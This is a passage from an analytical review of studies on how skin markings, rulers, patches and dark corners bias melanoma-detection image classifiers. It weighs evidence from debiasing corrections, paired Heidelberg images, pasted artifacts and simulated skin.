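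The published margins of error cover only the variation between ten training runs, not the uncertainty from having few patients. If a fifth of the PH2 images show melanoma, an AUC of 0.85 on 200 images would have a standard error of about four percentage points. Comparing two methods on the same images is more precise, but a small, consistent gain on PH2 could still disappear with another 200 images.

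### Why the gains differed

Bissoto and colleagues think that the corrections helped on PH2 and PAD-UFES-20 because these sets share artifacts with the training images. On this explanation, the networks learned to ignore particular artifacts but not to rely more on medically relevant features. The corrections could therefore help little on sets without those artifacts, such as the Atlas.

This explanation fits PH2 best, because dark corners occur in PH2 and have the strongest correlation with melanoma in the level 1 training set. But how much an artifact matters depends on how it is distributed between melanomas and benign lesions. If every image had dark corners, a network that always responds to them in the same way would rank the lesions as well as if none did. Bissoto and colleagues do not report how artifacts are distributed between melanomas and benign lesions in any external set.

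Ink is a weak explanation for the gains on PAD-UFES-20. The corrected networks did better at every level of training bias, although ink correlates only weakly with melanoma even in the most biased training set. The gains also appeared with NoiseCrop, which enlarges the lesion. People probably take smartphone photographs from varying distances, so enlarging the lesion could make these images more like the dermoscopic images used in training.

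Bissoto and colleagues thought the random background was unlikely to explain NoiseCrop's poor results on the other three sets, because NoiseCrop had worked so well on the ISIC 2019 trap test. However, removing misleading artifacts helps so much on that test that the gain could outweigh considerable harm from the noise. On an external set with few misleading artifacts, there might be no such gain to offset the harm.

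They found it more plausible, and more worrying, that hiding the background keeps a network from using other weak clues that happen to work on the external images. If so, the other networks' higher scores may be too optimistic. The large-box network's success on the Atlas in 2019 gives this some support, since it suggests that some information from outside the lesion carries over from ISIC.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei also trained ResNeXt-101 on ISIC images without strengthening any bias, and removed ruler information from it. In one of their tables, the apparent large gains on external sets are relative to a different network, EfficientNet-B3, whose scores are in the baseline row. The table below uses the ResNeXt-101 baseline from elsewhere in their paper. Asan is a collection of 852 clinical photographs, and the last two rows are the image sets that Brinker and colleagues showed to dermatologists.

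| Test set | No correction | Ruler information removed |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas, dermoscopic | 0.819 | 0.818 |
| Atlas, clinical | 0.616 | 0.610 |
| Asan | 0.768 | 0.760 |
| Brinker, dermoscopic | 0.853 | 0.886 |
| Brinker, clinical | 0.744 | 0.882 |

The correction made almost no difference on the Atlas, just as GroupDRO made almost none on the dermoscopic images. It helped on Brinker and colleagues' dermoscopic images, which come from the ISIC archive and so probably have the same kinds of rulers as the training images. Shared artifacts could explain that gain, but they do not obviously explain the larger gain on clinical photographs. Each of these two sets has only 20 malignant lesions, so neither gain is strong evidence.

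Removing information about the camera sometimes helped more. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used image dimensions as a stand-in for the camera, and the best method raised ResNeXt-101's score on Asan from 0.768 to 0.857. That gain would fit the view that hidden differences in equipment matter more than visible artifacts, but the same method lowered the score of another network, ResNet-101, on all five test sets.

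### The same lesion with and without ink or a ruler

A test set from the University of Heidelberg comes close to the ideal experiment of photographing each lesion twice. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a network already approved as a medical device in Europe on 130 lesions, 23 malignant and 107 benign. Each lesion appears in one image without ink and another with violet surgical ink.

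The ink raised the network's melanoma scores, so the network mistook more moles for melanomas. This drop in specificity was significant, according to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019). Cropping the ink out of the images helped, but Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei note that an experienced dermatologist has to do the cropping to avoid losing important parts of the picture.

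The device's training images were not public, so to reproduce the effect, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei biased their own ISIC training set, removing benign images with ink and adding 20 copies of each malignant one. They made a second training set with the same kind of bias for rulers, using 18 copies. For the ruler test, they pasted rulers onto the ink-free Heidelberg images. The table gives the AUCs, averaged over six runs.

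| Correction | Without ink | With ink | Without ruler | With ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
| Turning a Blind Eye | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| Combination of both | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

Both images show the same lesion, so these drops cannot come from harder lesions, a different mix of diagnoses or a different hospital. Any of these could explain a drop on a trap split. The ruler result leaves even fewer other explanations because the photograph under the ruler is also the same.

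These tests and the trap splits both show that a network trained on strongly biased images uses the artifact, and that corrections reduce the effect but don't eliminate it. Learning Not to Learn gained 5.5 points for ink and 4.3 for rulers, compared with 6.7 for ResNet-18 on the trap test. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei are nevertheless more optimistic about the method than Bissoto and colleagues were in 2020. They object that the 2020 study tried to remove seven artifacts at once without testing each artifact head separately, so some heads may have harmed the others.

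The lesions in the Heidelberg set are easy for these networks, which reach AUCs of 0.99 and above. An artifact changes the ranking only if it outweighs strong evidence from the lesion, so the same networks' AUCs would probably drop more on difficult lesions. Because the set has only 23 malignant lesions, the measured drops are also less precise than the small differences between runs suggest.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei's AUCs can miss part of the effect, because every image in the "with" columns has the artifact. Suppose a model scores a mole at 0.4 and a melanoma at 0.7, and ink adds 0.2 to both. The mole now scores 0.6 and crosses a cutoff of 0.5, the kind of false alarm Winkler and colleagues saw. But the melanoma still ranks higher, so the AUC stays the same. Ink lowers the AUC only if it affects some lesions more than others.

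The same pairs would allow a much stricter trap test. Researchers could use the inked image of each benign lesion and the ink-free image of each malignant one. In the example, the mole would score 0.6 and the melanoma 0.7, so the gap would shrink from 0.3 to 0.1. Researchers could also choose images to produce any other correlation between ink and diagnosis without changing the lesions. Nobody seems to have published this test.

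### Artifacts pasted into ISIC images

Pasting artifacts into images lets researchers test one artifact at a time on thousands of lesions. Mikołajczyk and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B2 on 30,118 real images from the 2019 and 2020 ISIC collections, without strengthening any bias. They then pasted each of 25 artifacts separately into 7,530 test images and counted how often the predicted diagnosis changed. The table gives averages over the five versions of each artifact. They also tested ordinary hair, which changed only 27 predictions.

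| Pasted artifact | Predictions changed | Malignant to benign | Benign to malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | 129 | 24 | 104 |
| Ruler | 81 | 76 | 5 |
| Dense hair | 109 | 90 | 19 |
| Short hair | 77 | 67 | 10 |

These artifacts changed fewer than 2% of the predictions, but the effect on malignant lesions was larger. On average, a ruler changed the prediction from malignant to benign for 7.5% of them, which would mean missed cancers in a clinic. Trap scores cannot provide such estimates for an ordinary classifier, because they come from networks trained on data with artificially strong correlations.

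Pasting rulers into images mostly shifted the network's predictions toward benign. This is surprising because rulers are more common with malignant lesions in the human labels, including those by Mikołajczyk and colleagues. The network may have learned to respond to particular kinds of ruler, and the five pasted ones may resemble those beside benign lesions. The pasted rulers may also have covered something important or looked unnatural.

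The five rulers differed greatly in how many predictions they changed. The median was 29 and the mean was 81, so one or two rulers must have caused most of the changes. Frames varied even more. Thin frames usually changed predictions from malignant to benign, and large frames did the reverse. A trap split uses one yes/no label for all dark corners, so it cannot separate these opposite effects.

Pasted patches had a far larger effect. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) trained VGG16 on ISIC images in which patches appeared with 46% of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. When they pasted patches into 361 malignant test images, leaving out those in which a patch overlapped the lesion, sensitivity fell from 0.886 to 0.191.

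The drop of 69.5 percentage points is across all the malignant images, although Nauta and colleagues describe it as an error on 69.5% of those the network had first classified correctly. If none of the network's initial errors became correct answers, it misclassified about 78% of the malignant images it had first got right. This is close to the 74.9% in *S²COPE*, which used a different kind of classifier.

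In the reverse test, a second network, trained to fill gaps in skin images, replaced the patches in benign images with artificial skin. Specificity on these images fell from 0.999 to 0.788. The classifier still labeled most of the lesions benign without the patches, so it had not relied on patches alone.

Counts of changed diagnoses share a weakness with trap scores. A network with strong evidence from the lesion will change its answer less often, even if it gives the artifact just as much weight. This could be why the more accurate networks tested by Mikołajczyk and colleagues tended to change fewer predictions. It would be fairer to compare how much each network's score changes before a cutoff turns it into a diagnosis. Nauta and colleagues measured this change and found that a pasted patch lowered the predicted probability of malignancy by about 0.4 on average.

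### When a pasted artifact looks unfamiliar

A pasted artifact may change a classifier's diagnosis just because it looks odd. Nauta and colleagues have good evidence of this. They retrained a classifier after replacing all the patches in its training images with artificial skin, so it could not have learned that patches go with benign lesions. Its sensitivity still fell from 0.839 to 0.512 when they pasted patches into malignant images.

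The patches themselves must have caused the errors, rather than the loss of something important beneath them. When Nauta and colleagues filled the same areas with artificial skin instead, the predictions stayed close to those for the original images. They suggest that a classifier trained without patches makes unreliable predictions when one appears.

If the original classifier had the same problem, perhaps half of its 70-point drop would have occurred without the shortcut. The true share could be lower, because the original classifier had already seen thousands of patches, so they were not new to it. A pasting experiment therefore needs a comparison network that could not have learned the shortcut. Mikołajczyk and colleagues had no such network for their frames, rulers and hair.

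Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei cite a 2021 study by Winkler and colleagues in Heidelberg that found no significant difference between the effects of rulers pasted onto images and real rulers on the skin. This is somewhat reassuring for tests that use pasted rulers, but a small study can miss a difference, and the finding does not necessarily apply to artifacts pasted by other methods.

OASIS simulates the whole scene instead of pasting artifacts into images. Sizikova built three-dimensional models of skin and placed a ruler, colored patch or black ring in front of a virtual camera. The simulator can also make the hair denser or the blood vessels more visible, and it can produce the same picture with and without an artifact. The same light falls on the skin and the artifact, so the transition between them looks more natural. The dataset has 48,642 images with exact masks.

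So far, these images have been used to test programs that outline lesions, but not programs that diagnose them. Sizikova left out diagnosis because the simulated lesions have no biopsy results and don't represent any particular disease. Without diagnoses, researchers can't calculate an AUC, but they could still measure how much a simulated ruler changes a classifier's score for the same lesion. The result might not apply to real photographs, since Sizikova found that programs trained only on simulated images did worse on real ones.

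Any such test should compare the paired images. In OASIS, rulers, patches and dark frames appear only with small lesions, so comparing all images with and without a ruler would partly compare small lesions with large ones.

Sizikova also used the pairs to train an image editor that adds artifacts to real ISIC photographs, whose diagnoses are known. The editor could provide a more realistic insertion test, but researchers would first have to check that it leaves the lesion unchanged, because it regenerates the whole picture. It removed hair and dark frames more successfully than rulers and patches.

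### Lesions that come with the artifacts

Trap splits use real artifacts, so they avoid the problem of unnatural images. They can also test many artifacts together, including gel borders, which none of the insertion experiments covered. But when a solver moves an image to the test set, the lesion moves too, and Nauta and colleagues' results show how much this can matter.

Their original classifier had a specificity of 0.537 on benign images that never had a patch and 0.788 on benign images from which they had erased one. Neither group showed a patch when tested, so the second must have been easier for some other reason. Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches tend to occur beside lesions that are more clearly benign. The images could also share a camera or a type of patient. Traces left by the erasing are a less likely reason, because filling random areas in other images had little effect.

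The difference is even larger for the retrained classifier. Its specificity was 0.993 on the images with erased patches and 0.775 on all the benign test images. These figures imply a specificity of only about 0.58 on the benign images that never had a patch. In the ISIC 2019 trap splits, the association between patches and benign lesions is stronger in the test set than in the training set. The test set may therefore contain an unusual number of easy benign lesions, which would raise the scores of all networks, including those that ignore patches.

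Error rates on unaltered images have the same weakness. Bissoto and colleagues (2022) cite an analysis of the 2019 ISIC challenge by Combalia and colleagues (2022), who measured the top-ranked programs' errors on images with artifacts. Ink was particularly harmful for recognizing melanoma. This evidence is valuable because it comes from leading programs and real photographs, and nobody had strengthened a bias in training. But doctors may put ink beside unusual or difficult melanomas, which would produce more errors even if the programs ignored the ink.

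Basal cell carcinoma could explain this finding despite the weak correlation between ink and melanoma in ISIC 2019. The challenge included images of this cancer, which often contain pen marks, so a program could mistake a melanoma with ink for a carcinoma. The trap splits cannot detect this error because they leave out carcinomas.
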